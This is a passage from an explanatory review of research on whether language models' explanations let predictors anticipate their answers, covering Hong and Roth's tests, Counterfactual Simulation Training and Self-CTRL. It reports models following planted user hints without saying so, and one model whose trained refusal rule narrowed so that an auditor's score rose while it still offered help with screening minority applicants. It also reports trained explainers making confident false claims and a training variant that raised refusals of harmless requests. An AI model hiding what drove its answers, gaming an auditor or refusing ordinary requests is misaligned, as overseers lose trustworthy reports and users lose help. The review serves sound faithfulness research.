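| Written by GPT-3.5 | 49.7 | 30.1 | 20.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 52.5 | 33.1 | 14.9 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 58 | 58 |
| Presupposition flip | 53.4 | 30.7 | 18.6 | 36 | 40 |
| Lexical substitution | 40.1 | 33.2 | 15.1 | 76 | 80 |
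| Scalar adjustment | 39.7 | 31.1 | 23.4 | 82 | 84 |
| Contextualization | 34.9 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 76 | 82 |

With GPT-4.1 as the predictor, a researcher would report a gain of 23 points using only scalar adjustments, but 1 point using only contextualization. In contextualization questions, the added fact often settles the answer by itself, as with the tiger, and GPT-4.1 was already right 82 per cent of the time without an explanation. Contextualization produced the smallest gains for both models but the largest for people.

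### Weaker and stronger predictors

Averaged over all the explanations and question sets, the gain was about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. The stronger model predicted better without explanations, so it had less room to improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found the same pattern on its tables, with gains of about 5 points for the stronger predictors and 11 or 12 for the weaker ones. All five predictors still ranked the target models in a broadly similar order. A gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the predictor, so gains from different predictors should not be compared directly.

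The scoring rule also made the gains in Hong and Roth's study larger, because predictors could decline to guess and declining counted as a wrong answer. On the questions written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 answered 57 per cent without the chains of thought and 91 per cent with them. When it answered, it was right 84 per cent of the time without them and 88 per cent with them. If its accuracy when it answered had stayed at 84 per cent, its score would have risen by 29 points instead of 33, so most of the gain came from answering more often.

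Answering more questions at the same accuracy is a benefit, but the rule exaggerates it. A predictor that tossed a coin instead of declining would be right on about half of those questions. If declined questions were scored this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy would rise from 69 to 85 per cent, a gain of 16 points. GPT-4.1's gain on the same questions would fall from 15 points to 7.

(Some of the published figures for single question types can't be right. For GPT-4's post-hoc explanations and lexical substitutions, GPT-4.1 supposedly predicted 56 per cent of the answers correctly while answering only 53 per cent of the questions. The table above uses the results for chains of thought, which do not have this problem.)

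### Repeating the original answer

A predictor that doesn't know what the target model will do can repeat the model's original answer. Hong and Roth call this anchoring, and measured it as the share of predictions that matched the original answer. Reading GPT-4's explanations lowered this share in nearly every comparison, usually by less than 10 percentage points. The largest drop was 24 points, for GPT-3.5 on presupposition flips. Where GPT-4's original answer was wrong, its explanations lowered the share by 20 to 30 points on the questions written by language models.

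Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help predictors stop echoing the original answer, especially when that answer was wrong, but this does not hold for every target model. When GPT-4.1 read Llama's post-hoc explanations of wrong answers, it repeated those answers slightly more often on most of the question sets.

Repeating the original answer is also often correct. Someone who always did so would be right on 65 per cent of the contextualized questions, about 60 per cent of the lexical and scalar ones, and about half of the rest. People's accuracy without explanations was also higher on those three types, at 76 to 82 per cent, than on the others, at 36 to 58 per cent. A high score on those three types may therefore reflect little more than a habit of repeating the original answer.

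Some predictors repeat the original answer too often, while those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* often predicted a change where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this second error. How often a predictor repeats the original answer doesn't show whether those repetitions were correct, so it is more informative to report accuracy separately for questions where the answer changed and questions where it did not.

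### More confidence, little more accuracy

The 28 people in Hong and Roth's study were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They first predicted GPT-4's answers without explanations, then saw the questions again with explanations. Unlike the language models, they had to answer every question. Their overall accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

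Each round contained about 700 predictions, so the gain amounts to 14 more correct answers. Whether chance could explain this depends on how many predictions changed between the rounds. If 28 went from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. If 57 improved and 43 got worse, the net gain would be the same, but the figure would be about 19 per cent. Hong and Roth publish only the totals, so readers can't tell how many predictions changed. Predictions by the same person, or about the same original question, are also related, so they provide weaker evidence than 700 independent predictions would.

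Even a reliable gain might not come from the explanations, because people had a second chance to think about each question. A comparison group that saw the questions twice without explanations would have shown how much the second chance mattered. Hong and Roth's data are compatible with no gain and with a gain of several points, although they write that explanations "yield measurable accuracy gains". The differences between question types are even less certain, since the largest, for contextualization, is six answers out of 100.

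Confidence rose much more, from roughly "moderately confident" to between "confident" and "very confident", yet more than a third of people's predictions were still wrong. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant reasoned that the model would call police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction. Others noticed when an explanation did not cover the changed condition. One wrote that the model had said a purchase was possible "if all conditions align", but that the new question changed the conditions.

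Higher confidence would be useful if it rose mainly for correct predictions, because people would then know when to rely on their own judgement. Hong and Roth report only average confidence, so their results don't show whether this happened. If confidence rose equally for wrong predictions, the explanations did harm. For example, a loan applicant who is wrongly confident about what the bank wants may change jobs without asking first. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's answers. This study suggests that a tester should measure confidence as well as accuracy.

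It also gives a reason not to rely on language models alone as predictors. On the questions that people answered, a language model's yes-or-no prediction matched the person's only about 60 per cent of the time, with or without explanations, whereas random guesses would match about half the time.

### Predictors that solve the task themselves

A predictor can also ignore the target model and work out the right answer itself. If the target model is usually right, the predictor will score well regardless of the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. Their target models classified texts, for example film reviews by sentiment, news articles by topic and short biographies by profession. As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, the predictor could study some examples and then predicted the target model's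 answers for new texts.

The simplest prompt contained only a task description and the class names. Other prompts added 20 texts with the target model's answers, explanations, or both. The explanations were scores for individual words, reasons written by a language model, or concepts. A concept is a pattern in the target model's internal calculations, presented as a short list of typical words. The predictor never saw an explanation of the text it was being tested on. The target model had misclassified half of the texts, so a predictor that always gave the true class would score 0.5.

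Predictors given only the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a predictor that matches all of the target model's correct answers must also match 40 per cent of its mistakes to score 0.7. These predictors had no information about the target model, so presumably the same texts were hard for both models to classify. Without a comparison to this prompt, a researcher might have attributed the whole score to the explanations.

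Explanations added little to the score. For three of the four predictors, concepts raised it by about 1 to 3 points, and written reasons did not reliably improve it. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, scored lower with most explanations than with none. The content of the concepts sometimes made no difference. For the class "dentist", one method produced a concept with the words "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", and another produced one with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods averaged 0.712 on the set of biographies that included dentists.

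Film reviews provide the clearest evidence that the predictors were solving the task themselves rather than predicting the target model's answers. Given only the class names, every predictor matched the true label more than 90 per cent of the time but matched the target model's answer only about half the time. Telling the predictor to reproduce another classifier's answers, even where it disagreed with them, did not help and generally lowered the scores.

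The explanations may have contained little useful information, so Poché and colleagues do not claim to have proved that predictors ignore explanations. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might use explanations better. The gains were clearest for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where a predictor can't easily find the right answer without help.

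One apparent solution is to hide the class names. If the predictor has to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1", it can't solve the task until it learns what the labels mean. ConSim, an earlier version of the test, used this method. Poché and colleagues checked it with a deliberately empty explanation that states only the real name of the class the target model chose. For a bank, this would be like telling the predictor that "Class 0" means "refuse".

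This explanation scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation when the names were visible. When the names were hidden, it beat every other concept method, scoring on average 0.022 higher than the best of them and 0.138 higher than no explanation. It contains no information about how the target model decides, so its lead came from revealing the hidden names. Replacing the names inside the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because words such as "teeth" would still reveal which class is "dentist".

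Poché and colleagues therefore recommend including such an empty explanation in any test with hidden names. They also recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks and a large share of the target model's mistakes, where knowing the right answer is not enough to predict the model's answer. These choices make it easier to see whether an explanation conveys something specific to the model. But the resulting score doesn't measure how often people would be misled in normal use, because a deployed model should be wrong far less than half the time. A bank needs scores from both a sample with many mistakes and a sample of ordinary applications.

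### Why chains of thought did so well on reading questions

In June 2026, Hong and Roth published experiments with Wikipedia passages in which chains of thought helped the predictor most, quoted sentences came second, and post-hoc explanations helped little. Their January study had found no such advantage for chains of thought, which produced average gains of 30.2 points for the weaker predictor and 14.9 for the stronger one, compared with 31.5 and 15.6 for post-hoc explanations. Chen and colleagues had also found no clear difference between the two.

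The passages are a likely reason. Hong and Roth's printed prompts for the predictor contain the two questions and the target model's first answer but no passage, although their description of the method lists the passage as an input. If the predictor was not given the passage, any explanation that repeated part of it would supply missing facts. Hong and Roth prompted the target model to cite evidence from the passage step by step in its chains of thought, but to write one to three concise sentences for its post-hoc explanations. StrategyQA has no passage, and a capable predictor has already learned many of the facts that an explanation might mention.

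A test with random quotations supports part of this account. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence from the passage added 4.5 points, while the sentence that had most influenced its answer added 16.9. So some of the benefit comes from seeing any part of the passage. The rest may not reflect knowledge of the model either, because two questions about one passage may depend on the same sentence.

The gains also depended on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the predictor of Llama's answers, the gain from quoted sentences fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from chains of thought fell only from 24.0 to 17.9. Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each target model, with or without the explanations as extra training data. Quoted sentences changed its accuracy by no more than 1 point. Chains of thought improved it by 15 points for Llama but only 3 for Mistral.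 The gain from chains of thought is therefore more robust than the gain from quoted sentences, but its size depends heavily on the test.

Llama's chains of thought produced gains of 24.0 points for its own answers and 18.2 points for other models' answers, which suggested that about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. But this comparison changes the target model as well as the explanation, and some models are easier to predict than others. Comparing explanations from different models for the same target is fairer. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

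| Source of the chain of thought | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | **24.0** | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | **18.4** | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | **22.3** |

Each column's value is highest when the explanation came from the target model itself, but the lead is small. A model's own chains of thought added 21.5 points on average, and those of other models added 19.6. Other models' chains thus gave about nine tenths of the gain, rather than three quarters. Mistral's chains helped more with the other two models' answers than with Mistral's own.

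Most of what the predictor learned was thus about the passage or the task. This can be useful to a reader, but it is not evidence that the target model described its own decision process. The remaining 2 points could come from the model's particular way of reading the passage.

### A checklist for running the test

1. Write down the rules for changing inputs before reading the explanations. Use at least two rules and report the results for each separately.
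2. Include changes that alter the target model's answer and changes that do not, and report accuracy for both groups. The second group should contain edits that look important. Karvonen and colleagues used edits that an investigating model had considered promising but that turned out to have little effect.
3. If you remove unclear or unstable test questions, also publish the results with those questions included. Karvonen and colleagues did this, and scores fell by a few points without changing their main conclusions.
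4. Give the predictor the complete original and changed inputs, including any passage, both with and without the explanation.
5. Make the predictor answer every question. If it may decline, publish how often it answered and how often those answers were right.
6. Calculate the score for always repeating the original answer, and the score for always giving the correct answer to the task. An accuracy close to either one needs an explanation of its own.
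7. Run the same test with an explanation from another model that gave the same answer, with a random extract from the input, and with a sentence that only states the answer. The gain over the best of these is better evidence about the target model than the gain over no explanation.
8. Use several predictors of different strengths and from different model families, and publish each one's results. If the explanations are meant for people, test a sample on people too.
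9. Record people's confidence separately for right and wrong predictions, and let a comparison group see the questions twice without explanations.
10. Choose the sample size in advance. If a fifth of predictions change between rounds and are independent of one another, detecting a gain of 5 points with 80 per cent probability takes about 630 predictions per round. A gain of 2 points takes about 3,900.

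## Training models to give explanations that predict their behaviour

A bank that runs the prediction test can retrain its model using the cases where the model's explanation led the predictor to guess wrong. Suppose the model refused an applicant with the explanation "her job is temporary" but approved a similar applicant who also has a temporary job and owes less. The bank can train the model to give a fuller explanation, such as "her job is temporary and she owes more than 10,000", or to refuse everyone with a temporary job. Either change makes the explanation predict the decisions, but the second also changes who gets a loan.

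*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method that starts from questions with explanations, such as "all birds can fly" for a question about sparrows. GPT-4 wrote related questions, and Claude 2 answered them consistently with the explanation, for example by saying that penguins can fly. Llama 2 13B was then finetuned on these answers. Its precision (the share of the predictor's guesses that were correct) rose from 66.7 to 73.3 per cent on the four datasets that supplied the training questions, and from 76.1 to 79.4 per cent on seven others.

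Training sometimes improved the explanations by making claims less sweeping than, for example, the untrained model's claim that TV shows are typically cancelled after three seasons. In another case, about the release order of two superhero films, the explanation barely changed, but the answers to related questions changed to fit it. As the penguin example shows, this kind of training can teach a model to be consistently wrong. Accuracy rose slightly on average, but when Llama 2 wrote its own training data for one dataset, its explanations became more consistent and its accuracy fell by 5.4 per cent.

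### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the predictor's success or failure to decide which chains of thought a model should learn from. In one of their examples, a woman has eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the model has to say whether this was morally unacceptable. The method has five steps:

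1. Make a pair of inputs. The original question contains a planted hint, here the user's remark that the answer is probably no. The changed question leaves the hint out.
2. Run the target model on both. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "no" with the hint and "yes" without it.
3. Ask a predictor, another language model, to read the original question, the chain of thought and the answer, and to guess the answer to the changed question. The chain of thought never mentioned the user's opinion, and the predictor guessed wrong. The predictor also makes a guess without the chain of thought, which shows whether the chain helped or misled it.
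4. Rewrite the chains of thought that failed. An untrained copy of the target model sees both questions with their answers and tries up to ten times to write a chain from which the predictor guesses correctly.
5. Train the target model to produce the good chains and avoid the bad ones, then repeat steps 2 to 5 on the same input pairs, for up to six rounds in all.

For each question, the last step minimises

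−*R* · log *p*(good) − 0.4 · *R* · log(1 − *p*(bad))

Here *p*(good) and *p*(bad) are the probabilities the model gives to the good and the bad chain of thought, each with its answer. The first term shrinks as the good chain becomes more likely, and the second shrinks as the bad chain becomes less likely. The weight *R* is 5 when reading the chain changed whether the predictor guessed correctly, so training concentrates on those chains. Hase and Potts also train the model on its existing answers to the changed questions, to keep its behaviour on them stable.

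The measure of success with hints is the G-mean, the square root of the product of two rates. These are the share of hint-driven answers that the predictor recognises and the share of unaffected answers that it does not wrongly flag. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets of inference pairs, moral questions and law questions, and by about 35 points on a general knowledge exam. A predictor that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the chains of thought. In the doughnut case, the trained model first argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no".

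Describing the test to Qwen3 235B in the prompt raised its G-mean by about 11 points, whereas training raised it by about 36.

Much of the method's efficiency came from rewriting. In plain reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several chains of thought and learns from those that happen to succeed. With rewriting, the G-mean reached 78 per cent after two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach the same score. On kinds of hint that the model had not met in training, rewriting reached 81 per cent and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67 per cent. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain from 137 to 187 words, whereas rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

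The method helped little with hints that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. Qwen3 235B changed its answer almost as often for these hints (18 per cent of the time) as for hints in favour of an answer (22 per cent). Training raised the G-mean from 34 to 72 per cent for hints in favour, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for hints against. The model learned to explain its training examples of hints against an answer perfectly, but this did not carry over to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect the cause is language models' long-standing difficulty with negation.

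### Why planted hints gave much larger gains

Hase and Potts also trained models on general questions. A language model wrote a related question for each original one, for example by reversing it or asking about something similar. They kept related questions on which the predictor and the target model disagreed about the right answer, so that the predictor would need the chain of thought. Training improved the predictor's accuracy by only about 2 points, and not at all on the general knowledge exam.

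The gap between 35 and 2 is partly due to the larger figure being a G-mean and the smaller one plain accuracy (the paper's abstract calls both accuracy). Suppose a hint changes 20 answers out of 100. Before training, the predictor identifies 4 of the 20 changes and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 84 per cent but its G-mean is √(0.2 × 1), or 45 per cent. After training, it identifies 16 and raises 2 false alarms, which increases its accuracy by 10 points to 94 per cent and its G-mean by 43 points to 88 per cent.

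The tasks also differ in difficulty. With a hint, the model only has to mention one conspicuous sentence and state whether it mattered, whereas with a general question it has to guess what a tester might change. In one example, the model was asked whether it makes sense for a father to stop taking his son camping because the boy can swim. The model said no, since being able to swim wouldn't prevent camping. In the related question, the boy could not swim. The predictor predicted that the model would accept this as a reason, but the model rejected it too. To prevent the mistake, the original explanation would have had to mention that campers don't need to be able to swim, which wasn't part of the original question.

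Hase and Potts tested this account by moving the hint from the original question to the changed one. The model now had to describe how a hint would affect it without knowing which of six hints would appear, and it guessed which one at random. If it wrote about an answer key and the changed question quoted a professor, its explanation did not help the predictor.

Good training examples are also harder to produce for general questions than for hints. For hints, the rewriter's instructions give the admission almost word for word, and nearly all its rewrites succeed. General questions have no such ready wording, and at most 70 to 80 per cent of rewrites succeed, even after ten attempts. Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two kinds of training, so a model that learns to admit to using hints does not get better at explaining itself in general. Karvonen and colleagues cite the gap as evidence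 that results with planted hints may overstate how well a method works elsewhere.

### Self-CTRL and the coin experiment

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, treat the choice between changing explanations and changing behaviour as a setting. The model describes in one chat how it handles a certain kind of input, and in a separate chat it responds to an actual input of that kind. A consistency score is high if the description predicts the response. In explanation training, the model writes several descriptions, and the ones that best fit its usual response become more likely. In behaviour training, it writes several responses, and the ones that best fit its usual description become more likely. The training loss is

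λ · (behaviour loss) + (1 − λ) · (explanation loss)

With λ = 0 only the explanations learn, with λ = 1 only the behaviour does, and with λ = 0.5 both do.

They first tried explanation training on a task where they could calculate the score exactly. Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, by writing out sequences of 100 flips. For 50 of the coins, it also learned to state the probability. For the other 50, it saw only flips. If the model writes *h* heads and *t* tails and states a probability *p*, the score is

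(*h* · log *p* + *t* · log(1 − *p*)) / (*h* + *t*)

If the model's flips give 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.7 probability of heads scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. The model therefore scores highest by stating the probability that matches its own flips, without anyone having to tell it the right figure.

Pres and colleagues trained it this way on 40 of the 50 coins for which it had seen only flips, and tested it on the other 10. They compared stated probabilities with the model's own flips using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that states the average probability every time. Training raised R² on the test coins from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Ten coins are a small sample, but the result suggests that practice describing some of its habits helped the model describe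 others. These habits are also simpler than a lending decision, because a single number describes each one completely.

### Training rules about refusals

The second experiment used requests that a chatbot might have to refuse, in ten categories such as privacy and hate speech. For each category, Llama 3.1 8B stated in two or three sentences what it would not write, what it would write and under which conditions. No formula can check whether a response follows such a rule, so a jury of eight copies of the model judged each response. Each copy was prompted to reason from a different moral outlook, for example by weighing consequences or duties, and the score was their average verdict.

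Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an outside auditor, then read each rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse or answer if the rule was accurate. It also predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. The table shows the results in per cent. "Harmful answered" is the failure rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and "harmless refused" is the refusal rate on 300 ordinary chats.

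| Training | Auditor right about refusals | Normalised gain | Harmful answered | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | −9 | 15.0 | 1 or 3 |
| Explanations | 92 | 81 | under 15.0 | 3 |
| Both | 91 | 66 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Behaviour | 62 | −29 | 0.5 | 10 |

(The paper is inconsistent about how often the untrained model refused harmless requests.)

Behaviour training made the model much safer, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The trained model refuses about one in ten, though Pres and colleagues write that the increase was not substantial. The stated rules may also have contributed little to the safety gain, because a comparison model rewarded by a judge that saw no rules did slightly better on the auditor's test.

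The rise from 36 to 92 per cent needs even more careful interpretation, because the auditor wrote new requests for each rule. One request was to look through university applications for signs that minority candidates might struggle with "traditional values". The untrained model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help anyway. After explanation training it still offered to help, but its rule for this category now prohibited only things like suicide methods, recipes for explosives and the addresses of public figures. The jury's score for the pair rose from 0 to 1. An auditor testing the new rule will ask about explosives, and the model will refuse as predicted.

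The 400 borderline requests are a fairer test because they were the same for every model. The normalised gain of 81 per cent implies that the auditor was right about 95 per cent of the time with the new rules, up from about 71 per cent with the old ones. But if a rule excludes only extreme requests, an auditor following it will predict an answer to nearly everything else. A comparison with an auditor who always predicts an answer would show how much the rules improve on that guess.

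Narrow rules can still be useful. If a bank learned from its model's accurate explanation that the model refuses applicants only for fraud, it would know the model was far too lenient. The trained rules describe the chatbot's permissiveness more accurately than the old ones did, although readers have to notice for themselves what is missing from the list.

The experiment worked less well on a second model, Qwen3 8B. This model answered almost every training request, so a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one, and the auditor remained poor at predicting its refusals. Pres and colleagues conclude that the training data must include requests on both sides of the boundary between answering and refusing. A bank would likewise need training data that includes both approvals and refusals among similar applicants.

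### Simpler behaviour

A model can raise its score by becoming easier to predict, regardless of its explanations. The extreme case is a model that refuses every request and correctly predicts that it will. To guard against this, Pres and colleagues also rewarded the model for engaging with requests that the rule allows, and continued to train it on ordinary instructions.

They also tested for the milder form by having the auditor predict responses without seeing any rule. It was correct on 73.0 per cent of the untrained model's responses, 78.5 per cent after behaviour training and 73.2 per cent after explanation training. The improvement after explanation training therefore came from the rules. Hase and Potts made the same check. On their law questions and one of their two sets of moral questions, the small gain for general questions came from more predictable answers. On the inference pairs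 and the other moral questions, the chains of thought had become more helpful.

Even the weight *R* can affect behaviour. According to Hase and Potts, a weight below 5 can improve the predictor's accuracy while making the model follow hints less often, and a higher weight can make it follow them more. They chose 5 because it kept the influence of hints roughly constant. Ignoring a stranger's hint usually improves the model's answers, but this should not count as an improvement in its explanations.

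One way to avoid the problem is to train a separate model to write the explanations. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for reward models, which score the responses of other models during training. It changes the responses, observes how the reward model's preference shifts, and trains the explainer to write explanations that fit those shifts. The paper reports more faithful explanations and better predictions for several reward models. The bank could do the same without changing its lending policy, but a separate explainer would lack any knowledge that only the lending model has about itself.

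### Explanations fitted to one predictor

Training can also tailor a model's explanations to a particular predictor. Hase and Potts obtained gains with two different predictors, but their main experiments used the same predictor for training and testing. Those experiments therefore don't show how well a different predictor, or a person, could predict the model's behaviour from the trained explanations.

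Pres and colleagues switched from a jury of Llama models in training to Gemini in testing. The gains from explanation training remained. Behaviour training did worse, with the auditor correct on only 62 per cent of refusals. Pres and colleagues suggest this is because Llama and Gemini interpret the same vague rules differently.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 22,000 and 34,000 explanations of their own odd behaviour, which an investigating model had written after experimenting with edited prompts. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The models had apparently learned to imitate the style of a well-researched explanation without doing the research. They were trained to copy explanations and were not rewarded for a predictor's success, so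 this is not a direct test of the other two methods. But it shows why a bank should check trained explanations with predictors stronger than the one it used in training.

Training worked better when the same models had a narrower task, which was to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They improved on new conversations, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints. On the new conversations, they did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training for the task.

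### Stock admissions

Counterfactual Simulation Training discourages a model from simply learning to say that it is deferring whenever it sees a hint. The scoring counts it as a false alarm when the model says a hint influenced it but the hint did not, and the rewriter supplies examples in which the model says that a hint did not affect it. The skill extended to new kinds of hint and, in a smaller model, to three new datasets, with G-mean gains of 28 to 47 points. The failure with hints against an answer suggests that the skill still depends on the hint having a familiar form.

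It is also unclear whether the admissions describe how the model reached its answers before training. The trained model works out an answer without the hint, states that it will defer to the hint and then changes its answer. It may have learned this as a new procedure from the rewritten examples. Its explanation would then be accurate about the trained model, which is what a user needs, but would reveal little about why the original model followed hints.

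Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on Self-CTRL, tested in *Introspective Coupling* whether models trained to explain themselves only imitate their training explanations. They trained Qwen3 8B to state how its answer would change without a hint, using statements that were correct for the model before training. A penalty discouraged changes to its ordinary answers, but some changed anyway, and in those cases the training statements no longer described the model. A model that was only imitating would have repeated the outdated statements. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model described its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for exam questions with hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements of stories from Reddit and 63 per cent for refusals.

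Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues also found that the training statements had to agree with the model's current behaviour about 70 per cent of the time, or the model learned to describe neither behaviour. In another experiment, they taught a model new answers to nonsense questions while it learned to explain its answers to real ones. It then correctly explained its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5 per cent of the time, although no one had trained it to explain them.

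These results make pure imitation unlikely, at least for short statements about a known hint. But each model was trained and tested on a single kind of task, and none had to identify the relevant factor itself. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that goes a little further. It rewards a model for mentioning an inserted factor when that factor changed its decision and for leaving it out otherwise. It then checks whether a model trained on random insertions will also report when a user's opinion influenced its decision.
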